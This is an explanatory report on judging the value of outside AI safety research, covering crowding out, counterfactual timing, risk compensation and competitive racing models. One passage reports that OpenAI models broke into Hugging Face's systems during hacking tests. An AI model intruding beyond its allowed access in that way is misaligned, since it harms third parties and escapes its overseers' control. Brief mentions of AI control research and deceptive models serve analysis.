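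The post suggests that commercially useful safety work could even do a little harm, because a company will mostly spend the savings on developing AI faster. Published work could produce savings at every company that uses it. The writer doubts this matters much while safety budgets are so small, but separately argues that such work could prevent the visible failures that might prompt governments to act.

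The argument applies much less to work that helps prevent catastrophe but has little commercial value. Even when work is commercially useful, someone who cares about catastrophe may do it better than the person the company would otherwise have hired, who might settle for good scores and leave a deceptive model undetected. Some companies may also spend money on preventing catastrophe for its own sake.

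The writer doesn't think this mistake has distorted past funding much, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to work on anything relevant to catastrophe. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Companies now have stronger reasons to pay for safety and security themselves, so a 2024 judgment that some area is neglected may be out of date.

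All of this assumes that companies respond mainly to commercial incentives. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a LessWrong post, makes the same assumption and cites lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep talented staff. Its main example is cybersecurity, where a large industry grew as breaches became expensive. The comparison is reasonable, but it only suggests that companies will spend to prevent failures that cost them money, and a catastrophe may come without earlier losses to warn them.

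### A market with too little safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a way to test the argument more carefully. It considers a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or is fined. But the provider can charge higher fees for a safer model.

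The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much further training to pay for, and competes for customers. A firm's total safety training is

k + n^ρ

where k is the amount of its own training data, n is the amount of the provider's, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the provider's general data transfers to the firm's particular task. More training means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. Each firm therefore has a target, the point at which more data would cost as much as it saved, and makes up whatever the provider leaves missing.

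If the target is 100 and ρ = 0.5, a provider that trains on 2,500 examples contributes 50, and each firm adds the other 50. If the provider trains on 10,000 examples, it contributes 100 and the firms do nothing. The provider's work raises the total only beyond that point. With 14,400 examples, the total is 120.

This matches the forum post's argument but adds a limit. Crowding out is complete while the firms still do some of the work and stops once they do none. Tsoy also shows that the provider's extra work never lowers the total, although the model leaves out the possibility that firms use their savings to develop AI faster.

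The provider may still invest too little, because it pays for all of its safety training but shares the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power, and ρ is again 0.5. While the firms still do some training themselves, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The firms would pay it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, so they cannot arrange this together.

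As long as the firms bring the total up to their target, the provider's shortfall wastes money without making anyone less safe. Free safety data from outside researchers would only save the firms some of that money, so the model doesn't support having outsiders fill the gap. Even a market with too little safety can crowd out everything that outsiders contribute.

Changing the target does help. In Tsoy's model, the target rises when accidents become more expensive or safety training becomes cheaper. If doubling the amount of training halves the accident costs that training can remove, then halving the price of data raises a firm's target by 41 percent and lowers those costs by 29 percent. So a free set of safety data can replace what the firm would have bought, while a cheaper method of producing such data leads the firm to buy more.

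A legal minimum can also raise the level, because firms have to meet it even if they would have chosen less. Even then, free outside data mostly saves them money unless it takes them past the minimum. Tsoy warns that very strict rules could lead firms to stop using the model or could drive the provider out of the market.

The model assumes a single provider, identical firms and regulators who enforce their rules perfectly. Its most important limit for a safety funder is that it covers ordinary accidents but not catastrophic risks. A company can lose only what it has, so its commercial incentive to prevent a catastrophe is far smaller than the harm to everyone else. It will probably do too little work that helps only in extreme cases, so outsiders who do that work will displace less of the company's own.

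### Which safety work companies publish

If commercial incentives matter as much as the forum post suggests, we would expect companies to concentrate on safety work that helps sell their products. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers on making AI development safer, put each in one category, and considered how the work would affect a company's reputation, regulation and products.

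| Area | Papers | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may eventually improve products |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows companies to sell AI for riskier uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps companies satisfy regulators |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Could invite regulation and legal liability |
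| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful for products, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Allows wider use, but has little publicity value |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies had some commercial reason to work on all of them. But interpretability came second even though its benefits to customers were remote. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, which may reflect that company's values and history. The counts leave out unpublished work, such as robustness research that a company might keep secret so that attackers can't learn from it. The search also missed relevant work by DeepMind on interacting systems.

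Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting deliberately misaligned test models, interacting systems and fundamentally safer designs. They thought companies might take up control if outside researchers showed it was promising. There is some sign that this has happened. In May 2026, Redwood Research tested control methods that it described as similar to features of two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The similarity doesn't prove that outside research gave the companies the idea, because companies that sell AI agents have their own reasons to stop the agents from doing damage.

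*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,178 papers on AI risk and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared the three companies above, plus Meta and Microsoft, with six leading American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using a system, such as bias.

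Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on AI in healthcare and finance, and on misinformation and addictive features. These gaps may be good targets for a funder who cares about those harms, but most have little to do with losing control of AI. They are also harder to explain by commercial pressure, since a misleading medical answer could be expensive for a company. Strauss and colleagues think both commercial pressure and concern about human extinction have drawn attention away from such problems.

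Neither set of papers can show what a company would have done without outside research, but they can help an evaluator decide where to start. Where companies publish a lot, the evaluator should assume they would have produced a similar result anyway, unless the programme can show otherwise. Where they publish almost nothing, the evaluator should check whether they are working on the area privately or whether it is unimportant.

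### What a six-month lead is worth

If a company would have developed the same method later, an outside programme deserves credit only for the time in between. If the method removes a fraction f of the hazard, the programme lowers the cumulative hazard by f times the amount that would otherwise accumulate between the date developers adopt its method and the date they would have had the company's version.

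For example, suppose the hazard is a steady 1 percent a month for three years, and the method removes a tenth of it. If nobody ever develops the method, the probability of a catastrophe is 30.2 percent. If an outside team delivers the method at the start and developers adopt it at once, the probability is 27.7 percent. The team appears to have lowered the risk by about 2.5 percentage points.

But suppose a company would have produced the same method six months later. The probability without the team would then have been 28.1 percent, so the team lowered it by only 0.4 percentage points, about a sixth of the original estimate. The team made a difference only in the first six months, even though the method works equally well for all three years.

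The evaluator will rarely be sure what the company would have done. If there is an 80 percent chance that it would have developed the method after six months and a 20 percent chance that nobody would have, the expected reduction is about 0.9 points, and three fifths of that comes from the 20 percent case. Evidence about whether anyone else would have done the work can therefore matter more than a precise estimate of the delay.

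People inside the companies have the best evidence. In May 2026, Shlegeris and his colleague Anders Cairns Woodruff considered how much outsiders miss. According to Redwood Research, Shlegeris's median guess was that working inside an AI company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He is unusually well connected, so other outsiders may be further behind. If a company starts using its own method 2.5 months before anyone outside hears of it, an apparent lead of six months is really only three and a half months, and the reduction in the example falls to about 0.3 points.

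The timing of the lead also matters. In Gan's 18-month scenario, most of the hazard comes near the end. If a method that removes a tenth of the hazard arrives at the start, and the company's own version would have come at month six, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. If it arrives at month 12, and the company's version would have come at month 18, it lowers the probability by at least 2.7 points, from 75 to about 72 percent.

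The shorter lead already accounts for the work that the company no longer needs to do, so subtracting that work again as crowding out would count it twice. The outside team's credit also depends on how the company's researchers use the time they save. If they move to another safety problem, the team deserves some credit for that too, but if they move to capabilities, the benefit of the six months could shrink or disappear.

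## Working out whether a developer offsets a safety gain

A developer that adopts a safety technique may respond by building or releasing a more powerful system. A simple model of one developer shows what determines the size of this risk compensation, and studies of road and racing drivers give some idea of how strongly people compensate in practice.

### The developer's best choice

The model comes from Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). A company deploys an AI system that either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. Researchers outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is and how widely the company deploys it. The company does no safety work of its own, so the outside work cannot crowd any out.

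Trammell assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the company values it. A catastrophe has utility 0, and survival with an AI system of capability C has utility C + k. He defines one unit of C as the amount of extra capability that the company values at one unit of utility. C = 0 is the capability of the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so k is how much the company prefers survival with that system to a catastrophe.

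The probability of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

Here C/S is the cumulative hazard. Doubling capability doubles it, and doubling safety work halves it. The company's expected utility is the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of surviving, or e^(−C/S)(C + k). To find the best C, set the derivative with respect to C to zero:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be zero, which gives C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, the company does best with C = 0, because it would lose more from the added risk of any dangerous capability than it would gain.

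Suppose k = 1 and S = 2. The company chooses C = 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 39 percent. Researchers then double S to 4. If the company kept C at 1, the risk would fall to 22 percent. But its best choice is now C = 3, which raises the risk to 53 percent.

Choosing C = 3 is rational for the company because it gives an expected utility of 1.89, compared with 1.56 if it had left C alone and 1.21 before the research.

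The result depends on k. The table shows what happens when S doubles from 2 to 4.

| k | C before | C after | Risk before | Risk if C stayed the same | Risk after | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 77.7% | 52.8% | 71.3% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 63.2% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 39.3% | 22.1% | 52.8% | 1.78 |

If k is positive, the company would rather go without advanced AI than suffer a catastrophe. Trammell thinks this is the usual case, and in this case safety work increases the risk. If k is zero, the company considers the two equally bad, and the risk stays at 63 percent however much safety work anyone does. Safety work reduces the risk only if k is negative, meaning the company considers going without advanced AI worse than a catastrophe. Such a company also runs the highest risk throughout, so a low offset share doesn't show that a developer is responsible.

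The company increases C until one more unit would raise its utility by the same proportion as it lowers its chance of survival. The proportional gain in utility is 1/(C + k) and the proportional loss of survival is 1/S, so the company stops when C + k = S. If S doubles, C + k must double too. With k = 1, C + k goes from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3. The hazard rises because capability has grown faster than safety.

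Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in farming that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as substitutes then buys more carrots and fewer potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Doubling S lets the company have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so it affects the company's choice in the way a cut in the price of carrots affects the shopper's.

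### A limit on useful capability

So far the company can always gain by choosing a higher C. In practice, even a company that ignores safety can gain only so much at any one time, because customer demand is limited and stronger systems cost more to build and run. Suppose the company gains nothing by raising C above 1.5. When S doubles from 2 to 4, the company now raises C only from 1 to 1.5. The probability of survival is 0.69, which is better than the original 0.61 but worse than the 0.78 it would have been if C had stayed at 1. The offset share is about 0.53.

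| Safety work, S | Risk with no limit on C | Risk with C limited to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 2.5 | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 13.9% |

With the limit, the probability of survival follows a U shape as safety work increases. It starts at 1, because nobody deploys anything dangerous, falls until the company reaches the limit, and then recovers. Whether a programme helps can therefore depend on its size. Starting from S = 2, adding half a unit of safety work raises the risk by about 6 points, adding a whole unit leaves it unchanged, and adding two units lowers it by 8 points.

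Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be very few crashes. Early safety improvements made flying worthwhile, so they probably increased the number of crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by giving up that safety for speed.

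Trammell makes a similar guess about heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because far fewer people use it. If heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it might eventually become more popular than alcohol and kill more people. In both examples, the result depends on how much people limit their use because they fear harm.

The sharp turning point at S = 2.5 comes from the simplified mathematics. Trammell expects a real developer's response to fade gradually as it approaches the limit. Making aeroplanes 1 percent safer might increase flying slightly, but by less than 1 percent.

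### When the developer misjudges safety

A company may also be wrong about how safe its system is. Suppose it always believes that researchers have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and no limit on C, it starts at C = 3 instead of 1, and the risk is 78 percent instead of 39. When S doubles, it chooses C = 7 and the risk rises to 83 percent. The error makes the company far more dangerous, but its offset share is 1.2, lower than the 1.78 for a company with accurate beliefs.

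The company may also misjudge how much further safety work achieves. Suppose doubling safety work halves the hazard, but the company thinks it divides the hazard by four. It then chooses C = S² − k, so doubling S from 2 to 4 leads it to raise C from 3 to 15, and the risk rises from 78 to 98 percent. If the company instead underestimates the work and thinks that doubling S divides the hazard by only 1.41, the same doubling raises the risk from 19 to 22 percent.

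Research that looks more effective than it is therefore does the most damage. An evaluator can check for this by comparing a technique's test results with what the company claimed for it when announcing a release. A commenter on Trammell's post suggested publicizing the difference whenever the claimed reduction in risk is much larger than the real one.

Trammell also points out that a developer would offset less of a technique's safety gain if it didn't know about the technique, but he doubts this is often possible, since developers usually have to know about a technique to use it.

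### The assumptions behind the result

The answer depends a good deal on the formula for survival. One commenter objected that some AI is useful and carries no risk, so the probability of survival should stay flat at first instead of falling as soon as C rises above zero. Trammell replied with another formula, P = 1 − C²/S, which is flat near zero. Under this formula, if k = 0, the risk is always one third, whatever the value of S. If k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises the risk from 15 to 19 percent, an offset share of 1.5. The change in formula therefore lowers the overall risk, but the developer still offsets the safety gain.

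The offset disappears with another formula. Trammell gives P = S/(C + S) as a further case where safety work makes it less risky to add capability, and writes that his results still hold. But with this formula, once S exceeds k, more capability always increases the company's expected utility, so the company raises capability to the limit. If k = 1 and the limit is 1.5, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 43 to 27 percent and the offset share is 0. Nobody knows which formula better describes AI, so an evaluator should treat 1.78 and 0.53 as illustrations.

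The effect also depends on which systems a technique makes safer. Trammell recommends work that makes moderately capable systems safer, but not the stronger ones that a company is holding back. Suppose k = 1 and S = 2.5, so the company chooses C = 1.5 and the risk is 45 percent. Researchers then find a technique that halves the hazard, but only for systems up to C = 1. The company now does better by reducing C to 1, and the risk falls to 18 percent. The whole benefit comes from this change in behaviour, because the technique does not reduce the hazard at C = 1.5.

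This advice conflicts with the case for research that carries over to later systems. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes from the strongest systems, so knowledge that stops applying before those systems arrive loses much of its value. Trammell acknowledges many other reasons to work on the strongest systems, including that companies are less likely to be doing the same work already. His advice is most useful for choosing between techniques that are otherwise about equally valuable.

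The model also assumes that outsiders finish their safety work before the company chooses C. If the company chose C first and outsiders then added safety work, it would not offset the gain. Real developers and researchers keep responding to each other, with delays.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay in the company's response could help. Suppose C/S is a yearly hazard that is 0.5 before the research, 0.25 until the company responds and 0.75 afterwards. If the company takes a year to respond and the dangerous period lasts 18 months, the research lowers the cumulative hazard from 0.75 to 0.625, and the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 46 percent. With these numbers, the research becomes harmful only if the dangerous period lasts more than two years.

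Commenters also questioned whether the model describes AI companies at all. One argued that the companies are not showing meaningful restraint and may never do so. Trammell largely agreed about companies in 2024, but expected restraint to become more common as systems became more valuable and more dangerous. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 supports that prediction, but it is only one case.

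Another commenter thought that companies and safety researchers disagree mainly about facts, not about what they want, since both expect great benefits from safe AI and would accept some risk to get them. Trammell thought preferences differ more than this commenter suggested, especially between people who care mostly about the next few decades and those who care about the distant future.

Disagreement about preferences affects whether the company's response is a bad thing. In the example with k = 1 and no limit, the company is better off after the research even though the risk has risen. Someone who values capability as much as the company does but has a k above about 6 would prefer that the research had never happened. Disagreement about facts affects how the company responds. If the company underestimates every risk by the same proportion, safety work still moves the risk in the same direction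 as before. It is more dangerous for the company to overestimate how much each new piece of safety work achieves.

### What happened when cars became safer

Road safety provides the best-known test of whether people offset a safety gain. Researchers in that field also estimate direct effects. For example, Science Serving Society describes a guardrail design that engineers expect to make a driver 10 percent less likely to die on impact.

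In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about a sixth. Sam Peltzman's *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975) compared this estimate with actual deaths over time and concluded that offsetting effects had cancelled almost all of the benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

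That suggests an offset share of about 1, but not all of it was risk compensation, because Peltzman also allowed for the safety features that people would have bought without the law. An evaluator of AI research would account for that part by asking what the developer would have done anyway, as with crowding out.

Later researchers mostly found a much smaller response. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found that they were unstable, that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, and that he had left out important factors. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) used data over time, as Peltzman had, and found some offsetting, but far too little to cancel the engineering benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his basic model with richer data and found little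 or no offsetting.

In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) looked at individual vehicles instead of national trends. He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 and adjusted for vehicle type and age. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. These collisions should have increased if the cars' drivers had become much more reckless.

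Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He maintained that his critics accept that people respond to safety and disagree only about how much.

The evidence on particular devices is also mixed. Reason's *Subtle Impact* reports a 1995 study by Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner, who found that drivers of cars with airbags caused enough extra accidents to cancel the benefit to themselves, but aggressive drivers may also be more likely to buy airbags. *Peltzman Effect*, a post on the Angry Bear blog, cites work by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav as finding little or no offsetting from compulsory seat belts. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* argues more broadly that tests of risk compensation usually give unclear results or contradict it, and offers motorcycle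 helmet laws as an example. That is a journalist's reading of the research, but it fits most of the re-estimates for cars.

Official counts of lives saved can't settle whether drivers offset safety gains by taking more risks. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, started from the crashes that happened between 1960 and 2012 and estimated how many more people would have died if cars had lacked modern safety technology. If some of those crashes happened only because drivers felt safer, the estimate includes people the technology saved from crashes it helped to cause.

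### Stronger responses in motor racing

Racing lets researchers control better for other influences, because similar cars race on the same tracks with known safety equipment. Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). Their data cover 1972 to 1993, according to *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that they could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer.

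Sobel and Nesbit found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless. According to The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, drivers had more crashes but were less likely to be hurt or killed. Their offset share was therefore above 0 but below 1.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, examined a NASCAR rule that required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to Econlib, but each race had more accidents, and spectators and pit crews were in more danger. The restraint didn't protect those people, so it affected them only by changing how drivers behaved. A single offset share for everyone at the track would hide the added danger to spectators and pit crews.

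Formula One drivers may have fully offset the gains from safety changes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them.

Trammell's model may explain the difference between roads and racetracks. A commuter who drives recklessly saves a few minutes, whereas a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Racing drivers are further below the speed they would choose if safety were no concern, so they have more to gain from each safety improvement. They also have rivals, which the model does not include.

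An AI company whose next model could be worth billions may be more like the racing driver. But drivers can learn from frequent accidents, whereas an AI company might not get a second chance. The drivers in these studies also drove cars that someone else had built, so a more relevant comparison may be with car makers, who could have responded to seat belts by building faster cars. None of these studies measured whether they did.

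The lack of a visible response soon after a safety improvement is only weak evidence that people won't offset it. Drivers may take years to notice that fewer of their friends are being injured, and governments may raise speed limits even later. A safety researcher who sees no change in release dates a month after publishing a paper has learned little about whether developers will offset the gain.

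### Whether RLHF led to stronger releases

The most familiar AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Trammell suggests, without giving evidence, that because RLHF makes models more reliable, it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise.

To support the claim, an evaluator would need a case in which a company held back a model because it was too unreliable, then released it or a stronger one because RLHF had solved the problem. Even that would not prove the relevant kind of risk compensation, because the company might have been worried about offensive answers and bad publicity rather than catastrophe.

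RLHF can also lead companies to release more models without making them less cautious. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, so a company may release it because customers want it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes this argument about alignment techniques in general, and gives it as one reason not to do safety research at the leading AI companies. If the argument is right, the extra releases count as part of the behavioural effect even if the company wasn't holding back before. So the usual reply, that an unrestrained developer has no caution to lose, doesn't answer it.

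The most worrying possibility is that a company mistook polite answers for evidence that its models were safe in other ways. In the model, suppose k = 1 and actual safety work stays at 2, but the company comes to believe it is 4. The company then raises C from 1 to 3, which increases the risk from 39 to 78 percent, with no direct benefit to offset the increase.

It's unclear how much of RLHF's effect to blame on safety research. Companies had a strong commercial reason to develop something like it, and RLHF was the most common topic among the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. If companies would have developed it anyway, safety researchers mainly affected when it arrived. RLHF probably contributed to wider use of AI by making it more useful, but nobody has shown that it made developers less careful about catastrophe.

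### How much compensation to assume at the start

Without measurements from AI companies, an evaluator has to start from a presumption. One reply to the worry that developers will offset safety gains is that it should create only a weak presumption against safety work. People who worked on safety in other fields mostly didn't think about risk compensation, and they still reduced absolute risk. If risk compensation were a strong enough argument to rule out ordinary AI safety research, it would also imply that most past safety work did harm, which is hard to believe. And if all AI safety work stopped tomorrow, companies would probably continue developing stronger systems at about the same speed.

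Those who worry more about compensation answer that AI companies, unlike carmakers, can build systems they don't understand. Researchers fix the problems they can see, so the perceived danger may fall much further than the real danger. With cars, accidents would soon expose the mistake, but the first serious AI failure could be irreversible, and a single overconfident company might be enough to cause it.

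These differences give good reasons to expect companies to misjudge the danger, but they don't show that companies would react strongly to a change in perceived danger. The offset share depends on that reaction. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues for a harmful effect through a different mechanism, the differences between cautious and reckless companies, which a model with one developer can't represent.

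Part of the disagreement is about how much technical work can achieve, so people who agree about how companies behave can still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely without an internationally coordinated slowdown will see little direct benefit in a better training method, and even a small loss of caution among developers could outweigh that benefit. Someone who thinks the same method could prevent a catastrophe by itself will need evidence that developers would become much less cautious before opposing it.

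For most safety research, it seems reasonable to presume a low offset share. The more careful studies of ordinary cars suggest a share near 0, and the racing studies suggest one between 0 and about 1. None of these studies clearly found a share above 1 for the people the safety measure protected. For a developer already building as fast as it can, an evaluator can reasonably start near 0. If a developer is holding a system back until a particular safety problem is solved, a much higher share is plausible for research on that problem. An evaluator who assumes a share above 1 should be able to name the system the developer would release as a result and explain why it would be dangerous enough to cancel the gain.

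## Allowing for competition between developers

A developer with rivals has an extra reason to turn a safety gain into capability, because a more capable system may win customers from competitors. The single-developer model leaves this out. In some models of competition, rivals can use up a safety gain completely, while in others, certain kinds of safety research help rivals hold back together.

### The safety-performance trade-off

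In 2022 Robert Trager and four colleagues developed a model of companies competing to build a risky technology. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* is an interactive version from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It opens with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

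The explanation starts with a curve that shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. After the breakthrough, a company can build a safer system with the same performance, or accept the old level of risk and get more performance. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, companies that want to beat their rivals may give up the whole safety benefit to get more performance.

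A simplified example with two identical companies shows how. Each company chooses a level of performance, p₁ or p₂, and the first wins the market with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The winner's system then avoids a disaster with probability e^(−p/S), where p is the winner's performance and S is the amount of safety work. Each company values winning safely at 1 and everything else at 0. The first company's expected payoff is

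[p₁/(p₁ + p₂)] × e^(−p₁/S)

To find its best choice, take the logarithm and set the derivative to zero:

1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) − 1/S = 0

Because the companies are identical, they choose the same p, which gives p = S/2. The risk of disaster is then 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 percent, whatever the value of S. If researchers double the amount of safety work, both companies double their performance, so neither gains an advantage and the offset share is 1. A company without a rival would win with any performance, so it would choose a performance near zero and run almost no risk.

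If losing to a rival is less bad for a company, the risk is lower, but more safety work still doesn't reduce it. Suppose each company values losing safely to its rival at 0.5. Both then choose p = S/4, and the risk is 22 percent regardless of S.

As with a single developer, safety gains start to last when companies can't easily raise performance further. Modeling Cooperation calls this point the performance boundary. Suppose that in the original example, where losing is worth 0, no company can raise p above 2.

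| Safety work, S | Performance each company chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 39.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 22.1% |

Doubling S from 2 to 4 does not lower the risk, but once the companies reach the boundary, all further safety work does. Companies that care little about safety may already be there, so Modeling Cooperation suggests that safety research may do the most good when developers are careless. When developers are holding back, only a very large improvement is sure to help. The boundary can also move if a safety technique makes it easier to build more capable systems. Companies at the boundary will then use up part of the safety gain, though probably less than if they were holding back.

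In Trager's model, a safety improvement can increase risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and a particular formula would have to determine who wins the competition. Nobody has measured the effect, so this is a judgment about how realistic those assumptions are. It still gives an evaluator some reason to treat a share of about 1 as the upper end for an ordinary commercial race, and to ask for a specific argument before assuming a higher one.

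Governments and funders face a similar problem if they subsidize computing power, since developers can use it to improve either safety or performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power. A subsidy can also increase safety if it goes to one developer and is large enough to discourage the others from competing recklessly.

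### Leaders and laggards

Rivals are rarely identical, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race between two states in which one may be ahead. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Below that, any deployment may cause a disaster that harms both states, and the most powerful version is more dangerous than the weaker one.

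Each state values a disaster at −1, winning at 0, and losing at −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states. When e is 0.9, a state considers its rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Both states deploy the most powerful version immediately if its chance of causing a disaster at each attempt is below about 17 percent, and both wait if it is above about 20 percent. If the laggard then catches up before either state reaches level 3, they deploy only the weaker version.

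Under the rules of this example, when the danger is 21 percent per attempt, the overall chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 percent, because neither state uses the most powerful version before it is safe. If researchers reduce the danger to 16 percent, both states use that version at once and the overall chance rises to about 17 percent. Even reducing the danger per attempt to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, would leave an overall chance of about 5 percent.

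The offset share can't describe this case because the research has no direct effect to offset, since nobody was using the version it made safer. The whole increase is a behavioural effect. An evaluator should therefore report the behavioural effect as well as the share, especially for research on systems that developers haven't yet released.

Greater enmity between developers can raise the risk but never lowers it. But it makes safety gains more likely to last, because bitter rivals are often already using their most powerful technology. The same logic applies at the performance boundary.

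Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, but one that is closer behind and would hate to lose may deploy a technology it barely understands. If that laggard caught up, it could get the same performance with less danger. The leader may also take more risks to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is low or the laggard's technology works poorly, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk.

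These results describe the safest outcome that the two states could settle on, so a real race might go worse. They hold under several changes to the model, including adding more competitors and removing the perfectly safe level. Applying them to companies takes care, because a company that loses a market usually has less to fear than a state that loses a military advantage.

### When rivals hold back together

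In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they supported pacing, which means that developers would limit AI capabilities to what safety work can support. Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026).

Each firm increases its capability at a speed between 0 and 1, where 1 is racing and 0 is pausing. A safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge can support, rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may increase with how far above it the firm is. If the firm pauses while above the threshold, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

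A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is greater than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose both firms are at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. If both pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and they face no hazard. For each unit of current profit, their future profits are worth

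1/[r − g(α − β)]

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms may lose everything at the rate λ. The value is then

1/[r + λ − (α − β)]

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the hazard must be at least 0.08. If safety research advances three times as fast, so that g = 0.6, a hazard of 0.04 is enough, because pacing firms give up much less profit growth.

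This condition compares what the firms would earn if both paced or both raced, but doesn't show that either would keep to the plan. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. Their main results cover equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold. Below the same limit of (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start together at the threshold don't pace forever in any equilibrium of this kind. From that limit up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

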